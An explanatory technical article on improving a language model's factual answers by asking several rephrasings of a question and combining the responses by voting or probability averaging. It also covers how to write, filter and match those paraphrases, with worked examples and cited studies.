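# Combining a language model's answers to several rephrasings of a factual question

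## Why rewording a question changes the answer, and what combining answers is meant to do

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates how the text is likely to continue. People use such models to answer factual questions, and the answer can depend on how a person happened to phrase the question. Suppose somebody wants to know which city was the capital of Brazil until 1960. Three ways to ask are:

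- Which city did Brasília replace as the capital of Brazil?
- Brasília took over as Brazil's capital from which city?
- What was the capital of Brazil immediately before Brasília?

A model might correctly answer Rio de Janeiro to the first two phrasings, but Salvador to the third. Salvador was the capital only until 1763.

This case is hypothetical, but *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a real one. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, five wordings of the same counting instruction. The correct count was 10. Two wordings produced 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14.

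One remedy is to ask the model the question in several wordings or layouts and derive a single answer from all its responses. This needs no retraining, so it works even on a model that somebody else owns, but the operator pays for several calls instead of one. Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends partly on why the answer changes, and researchers disagree about that.

### Why equal meaning does not guarantee equal output

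A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given exactly the tokens that precede it. The probability of a whole answer *a*, consisting of tokens t₁ to tₙ, after a question *q* is the product of these steps:

P(a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The *q* in this formula is a string of characters, so two wordings of a question are two different strings. The model computes a separate set of probabilities for each, without comparing the strings or forcing the results to match. Training makes the results somewhat similar, because texts that state the same fact in different words mostly agree, but how similar they are for any particular fact is a matter of luck.

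For the Brazilian question the probabilities might look like this (again, the numbers are hypothetical):

| Wording | Rio de Janeiro | Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Many experiments on rewording use greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. This removes chance, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, and any difference between the answers to two prompts comes from the prompts. However, greedy decoding can also turn a small difference in probability into a completely different answer. In the second row, moving two points from Rio to Salvador would flip the output, which would show only that the model was close to undecided. In the third row, by contrast, the phrasing has shifted the probabilities a long way.

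It is much less clear what happens inside a model to produce these shifts. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest that equivalent questions map to different regions of the model's internal representation, which leads to different retrieval paths, and that models also rely on surface patterns from their training data. They consider this account likely but did not test it. The counting study traced some of the computation through the network's layers. Just before one late layer, the internal state was at 10, the correct answer, for both the original wording and a "how many" wording. The correct number was therefore apparently present in both cases, but the final output was 14 for the original wording and 10 for the other. That layer's own contribution had the same sign under both wordings, and the researchers declined to name a single mechanism.

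### Variants, votes and averages

A *single call* asks the model once, in the user's original wording, and is the baseline that any procedure that uses more computation has to beat. A *rephrasing* changes the question's wording but keeps its meaning and correct answer. A *format variant* keeps the question's wording but changes its layout by using different separators, labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, or reordering the options.

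Once the answers are in, the simplest rule is *majority vote*, which outputs the answer that the model gave most often across the calls, even if that answer has less than half the votes. The fraction of calls that gave the winning answer is its *vote share*. *Probability averaging* uses more information. For each candidate answer it takes the mean of the model's probabilities over the *k* variants,

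P̄(a) = (1/k) × [P(a | q₁) + … + P(a | qₖ)],

and outputs the candidate with the highest mean.

The two rules can give different answers. With the numbers in the table above, majority vote returns Rio de Janeiro with a vote share of two thirds. Averaging gives Rio 0.39 and Salvador 0.57, so it returns Salvador, because the model was much more confident in Salvador on one wording than it was in Rio on the other two. Salvador is wrong here, but if the confident answer had been correct, averaging would have returned it and majority vote would not.

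*Self-consistency* is closely related to both. It samples several answers to the same prompt, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and takes a majority vote. The name is a little confusing, because self-consistency is a way of choosing an answer, while *consistency* usually means how often a system's output stays the same when the user rewords the question, whether or not the output is correct.

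### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

People may combine answers to improve accuracy, consistency, or calibration. Consistency means that two users who ask the same thing get the same reply. Calibration means that the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

These do not necessarily occur together. Suppose a system is asked ten questions, each in two wordings, A and B. At the start, it is right under both wordings on four questions, right under only one wording on another four, and gives the same wrong answer under both on the last two. It states 90 percent confidence in every answer.

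| System | Right answers (A / B) | Questions with the same output under A and B | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 / 6 | 6 | 90% |
| Only accuracy improves | 7 / 7 | 6 | 100% |
| Only consistency improves | 6 / 6 | 10 | 90% |
| Only calibration improves | 6 / 6 | 6 | 60% |

In the second row, the system gives more correct answers, but its answers to four questions still change with the wording, and its stated confidence still exceeds its accuracy by 30 points. In the third row, it gives one answer to each question regardless of wording, but four of those answers are wrong. The change in the last row affects only the system's stated confidence, which now matches its accuracy, and leaves every answer the same.

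The third row is the most worrying case for voting, because the answers can agree perfectly and still be false. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines agreement separately from truth. Its measure, Semantic Stability, is how far a model's greedily decoded responses to several paraphrases of a prompt agree, whether or not they are true. The paper contrasts this with self-consistency, which varies the sampled reasoning and aims at accuracy.

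### Where the method comes from

Combining predictions from several versions of one input predates current language models. In image recognition, practitioners have long run a trained classifier on several cropped or mirrored copies of a photograph and averaged its predictions, a technique called test-time augmentation. This relies on the fact that a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Rephrasing a question serves the same purpose, but it is much harder to be sure that the meaning has stayed the same.

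Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, applied the idea to factual recall. Researchers at the time tested what a model had learned by giving it a sentence with a blank to fill. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that a model may know a fact but fail to produce it when given one particular hand-written sentence, so such tests give a lower bound on what the model knows. They collected alternative wordings by mining text and paraphrasing, then combined the model's predictions across them.

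Two years later, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency for a different setting, in which prompts make a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The standard practice was greedy decoding, which produces one chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 chains from the same prompt, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. They hypothesised that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different answers.

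This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The gains were smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions (85.2 to 88.7 percent), and on CommonsenseQA (79.0 to 80.7 percent). Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that chain. Corrected for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K, practically the same as the plain vote, because the model gave about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

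These results probably have little bearing on a question like the Brazilian one, because a lookup offers few different routes to the answer for sampling to exploit. The larger problem is that self-consistency averages out the randomness of decoding but not the effect of the wording. If a user sends the third wording, under which Salvador has a probability of 0.80, a majority vote over 40 samples will almost always return Salvador, with a high vote share. Rephrasing the question is the only one of these procedures that could expose the problem.

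### How much of the instability is real

Much of the evidence that wording matters comes from changing a prompt and measuring how a benchmark score changes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, note that switching the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. But they argue that these changes are largely due to how the answers are graded.

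Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions and the requested answer format, but not the questions. They graded the responses in two ways. In the conventional, rigid way, they compared the probabilities of the listed options, or extracted an answer by pattern matching and checked it against the key. In the other, they showed a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and asked it whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

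On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under rigid grading, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the conventional grader already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were about equally stable under either method. This is good evidence that rigid grading caused the instability.

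A language model used as a judge may also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions, while keeping nearly the same meaning, produced agreement between verdicts ranging from 0.0 to 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking a short answer against a key is easier than most judging, though, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge and found close agreement with human graders.

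Besides the trouble with rigid matching, models themselves can stop answering in the requested form when a prompt is reworded. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and ran them on five compact models at temperature zero, the setting that removes random sampling. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22 percent of responses to its variants contained the correct label anywhere, and about 78 percent fell outside the permitted answers, often into conversational prose. The type of task predicted this drift better than the model did.

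The 78 percent may include some ordinary errors, because the two shares add up to 100 and there is no separate share for responses that name a wrong label. The figure would also be much less alarming if a rewording had dropped or blurred the instruction to reply with a bare label, since prose would then be a reasonable reply. Either way, a program that counts votes by exact match would misread many of these responses, including ones that contain the right fact.

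A good part of the reported instability seems to come from matching, but not all of it does. Part of the evidence for this is in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The verdict was the same for every template on 73 percent of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as a sign of stability. On the other 27 percent, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. Accuracy can still stay nearly constant across templates because individual questions flip in both directions and the flips cancel out.

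Faghih and colleagues measured these flips directly by rewording the question itself. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, filtered the rephrasings for equal meaning, and had a panel of four language models grade the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3 percent of the questions as first worded and 37.4 percent averaged over all wordings. It answered only 25.0 percent of the questions correctly in every wording.

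They also took the most common grade across the wordings of each question. By that standard GPT-4.1 lost 11.3 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly and gained 7.2 percent of the others. With 1,040 questions, that comes to about 45 lost and 46 gained, and the score hardly moved. (Only a researcher with the answer key can take a vote over grades. A deployed system has to vote over the answers, so the 38.4 percent that resulted is not a measurement of what majority vote would achieve.)

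Some of the remaining inconsistency is less serious than it looks. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording can fall but never rise as wordings are added. Models also moved between answering and declining to answer, which is a milder fault than asserting two different facts. GPT-4o declined 55.8 percent of the SimpleQA questions as first worded and 63.6 percent on average across wordings. Some rephrasings had also probably changed the meaning. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the rephrasings of GSM8K problems that GPT-5 judged equivalent, the rate at which the majority grade differed from the original grade fell by about half for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.66 to 1.35 percent. For the much weaker LLaMA-3 8B, it barely changed, from 13.68 to 13.10 percent. The strongest models in the study date from 2025, and larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, so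 current models may well do better.

The two papers' results are more similar than their titles suggest. Both tested GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. Hua and colleagues found mixed verdicts on 12 percent of 50 questions when they reworded the template, and Faghih and colleagues found mixed grades on 18 percent of about a thousand when they reworded the question. It is hard to tell whether these rates differ, because the first sample is small and the second study used three grades instead of two. Changes at this rate mostly don't matter for ranking models, but they do matter for answering a single user's question.

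Researchers also disagree about whether a model whose answers flip knows the fact. Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer in at least one wording as strong evidence that it does, arguing that a lucky guess among thousands of possible answers is very unlikely. That seems too generous for a question like the Brazilian one, where a model with a vague idea of the country's history has perhaps three serious candidates. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which deals with questions that a model answers correctly as first worded and wrongly when reworded, is more careful. It treats such failures as a practical signal of unstable knowledge and grants that it is hard to determine whether a model truly knows a fact. The quantity that matters for combining answers is the *correct share*, the fraction of a question's possible rephrasings that the model answers correctly. If a model is right in only one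 wording out of nine and its wrong answers mostly coincide, a vote will discard the correct answer, whether or not the model knows the fact.

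## Writing the rephrasings and format variants

A vote over rephrasings samples the possible ways of asking a question, so we can use it to estimate the correct share only if the sampled wordings ask that question. A language model can write rephrasings easily, but most of the effort goes into the harder task of telling good ones from bad ones.

### A working procedure

1. Ask the model, in one call, for about twice as many rephrasings as the vote needs.
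2. Copy the answer options and any instructions about output format unchanged into every variant.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Compare each remaining candidate with the original question, and discard it if the meaning differs.
5. Send the original and each surviving rephrasing to the model in separate calls.

*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) gives a complete prompt for the first two steps. It instructs the model to keep the exact meaning and the correct answer, change the vocabulary or sentence structure, and retain all the information needed to answer. The model must copy answer options with the same letters and repeat format instructions word for word. It returns each rephrasing between its own numbered markers, with no commentary, so that a program can separate them. One call produces all the rephrasings, so a vote over *k* of them takes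 *k* + 1 calls. The answering model can write its own rephrasings, since using a stronger model to write them did not reliably help.

The rule about format instructions matters because a rephraser rewords "reply with the letter only" like any other sentence. If the result is a vague request to pick an option, the model may reply in prose, the kind of drift that Liu and Meng measured. It is safer to remove the format instruction before rephrasing and have a program put it back afterwards.

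Faghih and colleagues wrote each rephrasing with a separate prompt that included a randomly chosen hint. Some hints were about structure, such as reordering the clauses or compressing the sentence slightly, and others specified a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. This takes more calls but guards against getting eight nearly identical sentences. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a much shorter prompt to get five paraphrases in one call. It instructed the model to avoid negations, presumably because a misplaced "not" reverses a question's meaning. GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language. A deployed system needs a fallback for these rare refusals, and the obvious one is to answer the original question with a single call.

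### Removing duplicates and checking the meaning

A duplicate gives an extra vote to whatever answer that wording produces. Under greedy decoding the second copy adds no information at all.

To catch near-duplicates, Faghih and colleagues divided the number of words a candidate shares with the original by the length of the shorter text, and kept only candidates that scored below 0.8. This rule is awkward for short factual questions because the names have to stay. For example, it rejects "Where was Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" as a rephrasing of "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" because the two share four of their five words. Rejecting it is probably acceptable, since there are better ways to vary the question.

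They then checked each candidate's meaning in two ways. First, they used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the candidate had the same intent as the original, with no constraint added or removed, and whether the two could be answered in the same way. Then they used a smaller model, trained to estimate whether one text implies another, and required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. Both directions are necessary because a question with an extra detail may imply the original without the original implying it.

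Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with this pipeline on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the benchmark. So a few percent of the accepted rephrasings probably still differ in meaning from the original question. Requiring a second judge to agree raised the figure for GSM8K from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent but left fewer rephrasings. The average question had 8.44 with one judge, 7.30 when GPT-5 also had to approve, and 4.37 when the second judge was GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini rejected so many more than GPT-5 that either it was rejecting many sound rephrasings or GPT-5 was passing many faulty ones.

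Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used a loop instead. ChatGPT wrote seven paraphrases of a question in one call, a second model labelled each "Same" or "Contradicted", and ChatGPT rewrote the contradicted ones until they were labelled "Same". In one printed example, the question asks who sings the Christmas song "Mary Did You Know", and the fourth paraphrase adds "during the holiday season". This may be partly because there were only two labels, since a slightly narrower question does not contradict the original.

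Regenerating until everything passes has another weakness. Suppose a fraction *b* of the candidates for some question is faulty, and the check passes every sound candidate but misses a fraction *m* of the faulty ones. The faulty share of the accepted rephrasings is then

bm / (bm + 1 − b).

If *m* is 0.2, this is about 1 percent when *b* is 0.05 but 23 percent when *b* is 0.6. So when most candidates for a question fail, the ones that pass are also less reliable, and it is better to go back to the single call than to keep regenerating until the quota is full.

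Model judges also miss certain kinds of problems. *SPARTA* (2025), which paraphrases text prompts for image-segmentation models, reports that judges often accepted paraphrases that were overlong or abstract, some of them close to riddles, and that they overlooked changes in capitals and final punctuation. *SPARTA* addressed these problems with a stricter judging prompt, a pattern-matching filter for capitals and punctuation, and a filter on embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of the original and the paraphrase.

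Similarity scores can catch a question rewritten as a riddle, but they are a poor test for small changes of meaning. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o edit 120 short texts, changing only the prepositions or only the dialect, and then labelled the results by hand. They accepted 82 to 89 percent and rejected the rest for changes beyond the requested one, lost meaning or unnatural phrasing. For the preposition edits, the median score on BERTScore, a common similarity measure, was above 0.99 for both models, even though 11 to 18 percent of the texts were faulty. A minority of these faults were changes of meaning, which affected four of DeepSeek's 97 edited texts and two of GPT-4o's 115. A model that is free to rephrase the whole sentence could well do worse.

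### An early test on factual questions

Before language models could write decent paraphrases on request, researchers used cruder tools. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, tested these on 12,500 facts from the Wikidata database, 500 for each of 25 relations such as place of burial or official language. They excluded facts with more than one possible answer and wrote one English question template per relation.

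Their program made 29 variants of each question. Two methods of replacing words with synonyms produced four variants each, translating the question into five languages and back produced four per language, and deleting the function words produced one. With the original question, there were 30 prompts per fact. Seven models from the T5 family and its descendants answered them. For each model, the program added up each answer's probabilities across the prompts, which selects the same answer as probability averaging.

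Kamoda and colleagues measured the effect as a ratio,

(number correct with 30 prompts + 1) / (number correct with the original prompt + 1),

in which the added ones prevent division by zero. Accuracy rose on three models (T5-Small, T5-3B and T0_3B) and fell on the other four. They describe the method as effective for smaller models, but the pattern is untidy, since T5-Large lost accuracy and the bigger T5-3B gained. When they varied the number of prompts, accuracy dropped abruptly on adding a single random variant to the original, and the effect levelled off only at 20 to 30 prompts.

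Kamoda and colleagues compared calibration on four models, and aggregation improved it on all of them. With a single prompt, the larger models in particular were often wrong when their confidence was high. After aggregation, high confidence went with higher accuracy. However, the researchers had to use a new definition of confidence for the combined answers, the winning answer's share of the total score over all candidates, so some of the improvement may come from that change.

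They blamed the losses in accuracy mainly on poor variants, and their example is the question "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", about the German philosopher. The correct answer is Heidelberg. The 30 prompts produced 18 different answers, of which "Erlangen, Germany" came up seven times and "Heidelberg" four times, and the system returned Erlangen. (These are counts of prompts. The system itself added probabilities.)

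Many of the variants are unusable. Synonym replacement produced "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer swallow?", to which the model answered "the throat". All four translations through Japanese omitted the philosopher and began "Where are the goodly places?", which led to answers such as the Mount of Olives. Translations through Russian and Spanish garbled his name.

But the bad variants explain only part of the result. All four votes for Heidelberg came from the same sentence, because three of the translations had returned the original question unchanged. And four of the seven votes for "Erlangen, Germany" came from "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried", with a question mark or a full stop, which is a perfectly good way to ask. Suppose a careful person had removed the duplicates and the nonsense. About four wordings would remain:

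| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | Heidelberg |
| Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | Erlangen, Germany |
| Where was Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | in the Munich Waldfriedhof |
| Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer inhumed? | Erlangen |

Heidelberg still has one vote, and Erlangen has two if the program counts its two forms as the same answer. Filtering cannot change the fact that the model answered only one of the four wordings correctly.

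Better variants did help on average. Kamoda and colleagues repeated the test on the four T5 models with paraphrases written by GPT-3, and this time T5-Small, T5-Large and T5-3B all improved, while T5-11B still did not. They had also removed the relation "follows", which was especially prone to bad paraphrases, so it is unclear how much of the change came from using GPT-3. All these models are far weaker than current ones. The list of faults is the main finding that still applies, since current models can still make some of them.

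### What each source tends to get wrong

Hand-written templates avoid most of these faults, because a person can check each one before the system runs. Li and colleagues took a similar shortcut on a dataset built from templates, paraphrasing each template once instead of every question. But one template has to suit every subject inserted into it. "Follows" in Wikidata links numbers, months and Olympic Games, and hardly any wording sounds natural for all of them. A flaw in a template also affects every question made from it, and users' own questions are not built from templates.

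Format variants don't need to be checked for changes in meaning, because a program can reorder the options or change the separators without altering the question. But a model may choose an option because of its position. Li and colleagues gave models a statement that contradicted an answer they had earlier produced from memory, then offered three options: the remembered answer, the answer in the statement, and "Uncertain". When the remembered answer came first, LLaMA2-7B chose it for 0.44 percent of one dataset's questions. When the first two options were swapped, it chose that answer for 59.37 percent. In both orders, it mostly picked the second option. The same swap raised the figure for GPT-4 from 13.29 to 21.44 percent and barely changed it for Claude 3.5 (0.65 to 0.43 percent).

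A single reordering can therefore replace one bias with another. With four options, four rotations put each option in each position once. The program should count votes by option text, because each letter refers to a different option in each variant.

| Source of variants | Typical fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Related word that is wrong in context | "buried" becomes "swallow" |
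| Back-translation | Unchanged sentence, damaged name or complete nonsense | "Gadamer" becomes "Gadmer" |
| Model-written rephrasing | Condition added or lost | "during the holiday season" |
| Hand-written template | Poor fit for some subjects | one wording of "follows" for both months and Olympic Games |
| Changed layout or option order | Preference for a position or label | LLaMA2-7B picks the second option |

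Model-written rephrasings are the sensible default for most systems, along with rotated answer options for multiple-choice questions. Deliberate misspellings take even fewer resources to produce, but Kozodoi and colleagues found that they improved accuracy less than rephrasings did.

### Why a yes/no version is not neutral

"Was Rio de Janeiro the capital of Brazil immediately before Brasília?" is not a rephrasing of the Brazilian question because the two can't be answered in the same way. Its answer is yes or no, while the original question's answer is a city.

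The yes/no version also has to name a candidate, which the user's question did not do. If the rephraser names Salvador and the model tends to answer yes too readily, Salvador gets a vote only because the rephraser named it. A no answer rules out one city without adding a vote for any other.

Averaging probabilities does not solve this problem. For the open question, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so a higher probability for Rio means a lower total for the other answers. But the probabilities of "yes" to a question about Rio and "yes" to a question about Salvador come from separate prompts, so both can be 0.8. A yes/no question can be useful for checking the answer the vote has chosen, but it shouldn't count as one of the votes.

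When the user asks a yes/no question, its rephrasings should be yes/no questions too, and "yes" has to mean the same thing in all of them. "Is the Nile longer than the Amazon?" can become "Is the Amazon shorter than the Nile?" but not "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?"

### Questions with more than one meaning

So far we have assumed that the question has a single meaning, which the rephrasings should preserve. Some questions are ambiguous, and each variant may then express a different meaning.

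Kozodoi and colleagues give an example from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in which the whole question is "Tariffs and quotas". The options concern domestic prices and the amount of the product sold domestically, and the correct one is that tariffs and quotas lower the amount sold. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrongly answered that they raise it, both for the original question and for two equally vague rephrasings. It answered correctly for two other rephrasings, which asked specifically about domestic sales.

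Kozodoi and colleagues present this as a success for voting, with three votes to two for the correct option. But the five answers they describe include three for the wrong option and two for the correct one, so either the tally or the list must be wrong. They also argue, correctly, that no variant added information beyond the question and its options. However, the rephraser took "domestic sales" from the options, and with that phrase in the question, the option about prices no longer fits. A strict equivalence check would reject both helpful rephrasings. If the system accepts them, its vote is partly a choice between readings of the question.

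Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, made that choice deliberately. They judged a random sample of 30 questions from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, themselves and marked 33 percent as ambiguous. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent from sampling error alone. One of the questions was "did colombia make it to the round of 16", which leaves out both the tournament and the year.

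GPT-3.5 wrote three interpretations of every question in three yes/no benchmarks. For each interpretation, a model stated the relevant facts and then answered, and the majority answer became the final one. For comparison, three different models answered the same interpretation, and the majority answer was again used. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4 and for the majority vote among three GPT models.

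| Benchmark | GPT-4, original question | GPT-4, vote over three readings | Vote over three GPT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 80.43 | 77.89 | 77.31 |
| StrategyQA | 74.89 | 69.69 | 68.03 |
| PubMedQA | 68.54 | 81.80 | 92.81 |

Rosales and Miret conclude that voting over readings works better than voting over models, based on how each vote compares with its own best member. In the GPT experiments, voting over readings scored on average 1.35 points below the best single reading, while voting over models scored 3.73 points below the best single model. With LLaMA models, voting over readings averaged 11.12 points above the best reading, and voting over models averaged 10.53 points below the best model. For someone building a system, it matters more whether voting over readings beats answering the original question, and GPT-4 did better on two of the three benchmarks when it just answered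 the original question.

The LLaMA gain is also doubtful. On StrategyQA, LLaMA 2 was right on 9.13, 6.55 and 8.08 percent of questions under the three readings. Scores that low on yes/no questions mean the scoring program mostly failed to find a yes or no in the response. Even if no two readings were right on the same question, the three together would be right on at most 23.76 percent of questions, yet the reported vote is right on 53.76 percent. Some other rule must have supplied many of those answers, perhaps a default for unreadable responses.

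Their hand analysis of the interpretations is more useful. In the BoolQ sample, every valid interpretation had the same answer as the original question. For instance, the answer to "Does the size of a rain gauge matter" is yes whether the person is asking about measurement, engineering or the environment. In the StrategyQA sample, about a third of the valid interpretations would change the answer.

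This suggests a way to decide when to ask the user what they meant. The system can first answer each plausible reading separately. If the answers agree, the ambiguity is harmless and the system can reply. If they differ, it should ask rather than take a vote, because the number of votes for a reading depends on how many variants the rephraser happened to write for it, which is weak evidence of what the user meant. For example, Colombia reached the round of 16 at the men's World Cup in 2018 but not in 1998, so if a question about this omits the year, rephrasing it won't show which year the user has in mind.

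Asking has a cost too. Let *p* be the probability that the user meant the most likely reading, *L* the cost of answering the wrong one, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Asking is better than guessing when

(1 − p) × L > c.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an interruption, the system should ask a clarifying question when *p* is 0.7 and answer when *p* is 0.98, preferably naming the reading it assumed. When there are only two readings and both answers are short, it can often give both without asking. The system then votes only across rephrasings that share one reading.

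### A checklist

Reject a rephrasing if any of these is true:

- Some answer would be correct for one wording and incorrect for the other.
- It adds or drops a condition, such as a date, a place or a word like "immediately".
- It names or hints at an answer.
- It calls for a different kind of answer, such as yes or no instead of a name.
- It changes a name, a number, an answer option or a format instruction.
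- It is nearly identical to a wording already in the set, or no one would naturally ask it.

Suppose the user asks "Which city did Brasília replace as the capital of Brazil?" and the rephraser returns seven candidates:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brasília took over as Brazil's capital from which city? | Accept | Same question, new structure |
| What was the capital of Brazil immediately before Brasília? | Accept | Same question, new structure |
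| Which city did Brasília replace as capital of Brazil? | Reject | Only "the" is missing |
| What was the capital of Brazil before Brasília? | Reject | Salvador also fits |
| What was Brazil's first capital? | Reject | The correct answer is now Salvador |
| Which coastal city did Brasília replace as Brazil's capital? | Reject | Adds a hint |
| Was Rio de Janeiro the capital before Brasília? | Reject | Names an answer and calls for yes or no |

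The flaw in the fourth candidate is the easiest to miss. Most people would read it as the same question, and a model judge may well pass it, but Salvador is not strictly a wrong answer to it. Adding "immediately" would fix it but make it duplicate the second candidate. Three usable wordings remain, including the original.

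## Matching the answers and combining them

Suppose seven calls return "Canada" three times, "United States" twice and "USA" twice. A program that compares strings outputs "Canada", with a vote share of three sevenths. If the program treats "United States" and "USA" as the same answer, it outputs "United States", with four sevenths. The model's responses are the same in both cases, so how the program matches answers can matter as much as how it combines them.

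Poor matching also favors answers with one usual form over those that people write in several ways, so it tends to undercount countries, dates, people with titles, and quantities with units.

### Deciding which answers are the same

It is cheapest to start with simple rules and leave only the hard cases to a model:

1. Extract the answer from each response, and record a refusal or an unreadable response as "no answer".
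2. Convert numbers and dates to a standard form. For everything else, ignore capitals, extra spaces, a leading "the" and punctuation at either end.
3. Replace known aliases, such as "USA", with one chosen name.
4. Compare the strings that still differ by meaning.

Numbers need separate treatment because a careless clean-up can merge different answers. Stripping leading punctuation turns −5 into 5, and deleting every full stop turns 1.5 into 15.

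The system also needs a rule for whether the "no answer" group can win the vote. Suppose the model refuses in four of nine calls, answers Rio de Janeiro in three and Salvador in two. If "no answer" can win, the system declines to answer, and otherwise it outputs Rio. Either policy can be sensible, but in both cases Rio's vote share is three ninths, not three fifths, because the refusals are a sign that the model is unsure.

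For the fourth step, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, used two prompts. With the first, which contained worked examples, they had the model shorten each long answer to a few words. With the second, they gave another model the question and a pair of short answers, and asked whether the two were equivalent. The second prompt has to include the question because two answers can be equivalent for one question but not for another. For example, "Erlangen, Germany" and "Munich, Germany" are different answers to "Where is he buried?" but the same answer to "In which country is he buried?"

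They also compared several automatic measures of agreement with labels from three volunteers, who judged pairs of answers to 100 questions. A measure based on these groups of answers had a correlation of 0.83 with the labels. One that counts shared words had a correlation of only 0.26, so word overlap is a poor test of whether two answers match.

When a judge compares answers two at a time, its verdicts can be inconsistent. It may match "about 1763" with both "1763" and "the early 1760s", but not match "1763" with "the early 1760s". If the program groups all answers linked by a chain of matches, a few vague answers can cause several distinct ones to end up in the same group. Comparing each new answer only with the most common string in each existing group is safer.

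When the permitted answers come from a fixed list, the program can instead match each response to an item on the list. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) asked a model what a document was about, got "journal", and used a second prompt to match this to the category "written work". They report that this method beat a standard prompt with solved examples by 33.3 percent on a 14-category task and 11.1 percent on a 4-category one. The list should include "none of these" so that the matching step doesn't turn an irrelevant response into a vote for one of the answers.

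### Four rules and what they need

Let vᵢ(a) be 1 if call *i* gave answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. Each of the main rules picks the answer with the highest score. With *k* calls, the scores are calculated as follows.

- Majority vote: V(a) = v₁(a) + … + vₖ(a)
- Weighted vote: W(a) = w₁v₁(a) + … + wₖvₖ(a)
- Probability averaging: P̄(a), the mean probability of *a* over the variants
- Averaged logarithms: L(a) = (1/k) × [log P(a | q₁) + … + log P(a | qₖ)]

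To turn averaged logarithms back into probabilities, the program exponentiates them and divides each result by the total over all candidates.

Suppose that a question has two candidate answers, X and Y, and that three rephrasings give these probabilities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First rephrasing | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Second rephrasing | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Third rephrasing | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Majority vote | 2 votes | 1 vote |
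| Probability averaging | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Averaged logarithms | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The vote selects X by two to one, and both averages select Y.

A majority vote needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model. A weighted vote also needs weights. Both averages need the probability of every candidate under every rephrasing. For a multiple-choice question, the program can read these from the probabilities of the option labels. For an open question, it has to collect the distinct answers, have the model score each one under each rephrasing, and add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer. Many hosted models return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens.

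Sampling avoids this problem. If the program draws one answer per rephrasing at temperature one, where the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, the expected vote share of an answer equals P̄(a). With many samples per rephrasing, Y would therefore get about 63 percent of the votes in the example, whereas it gets only one of the three votes with greedy answers. Drawing that many samples takes many more calls to the model.

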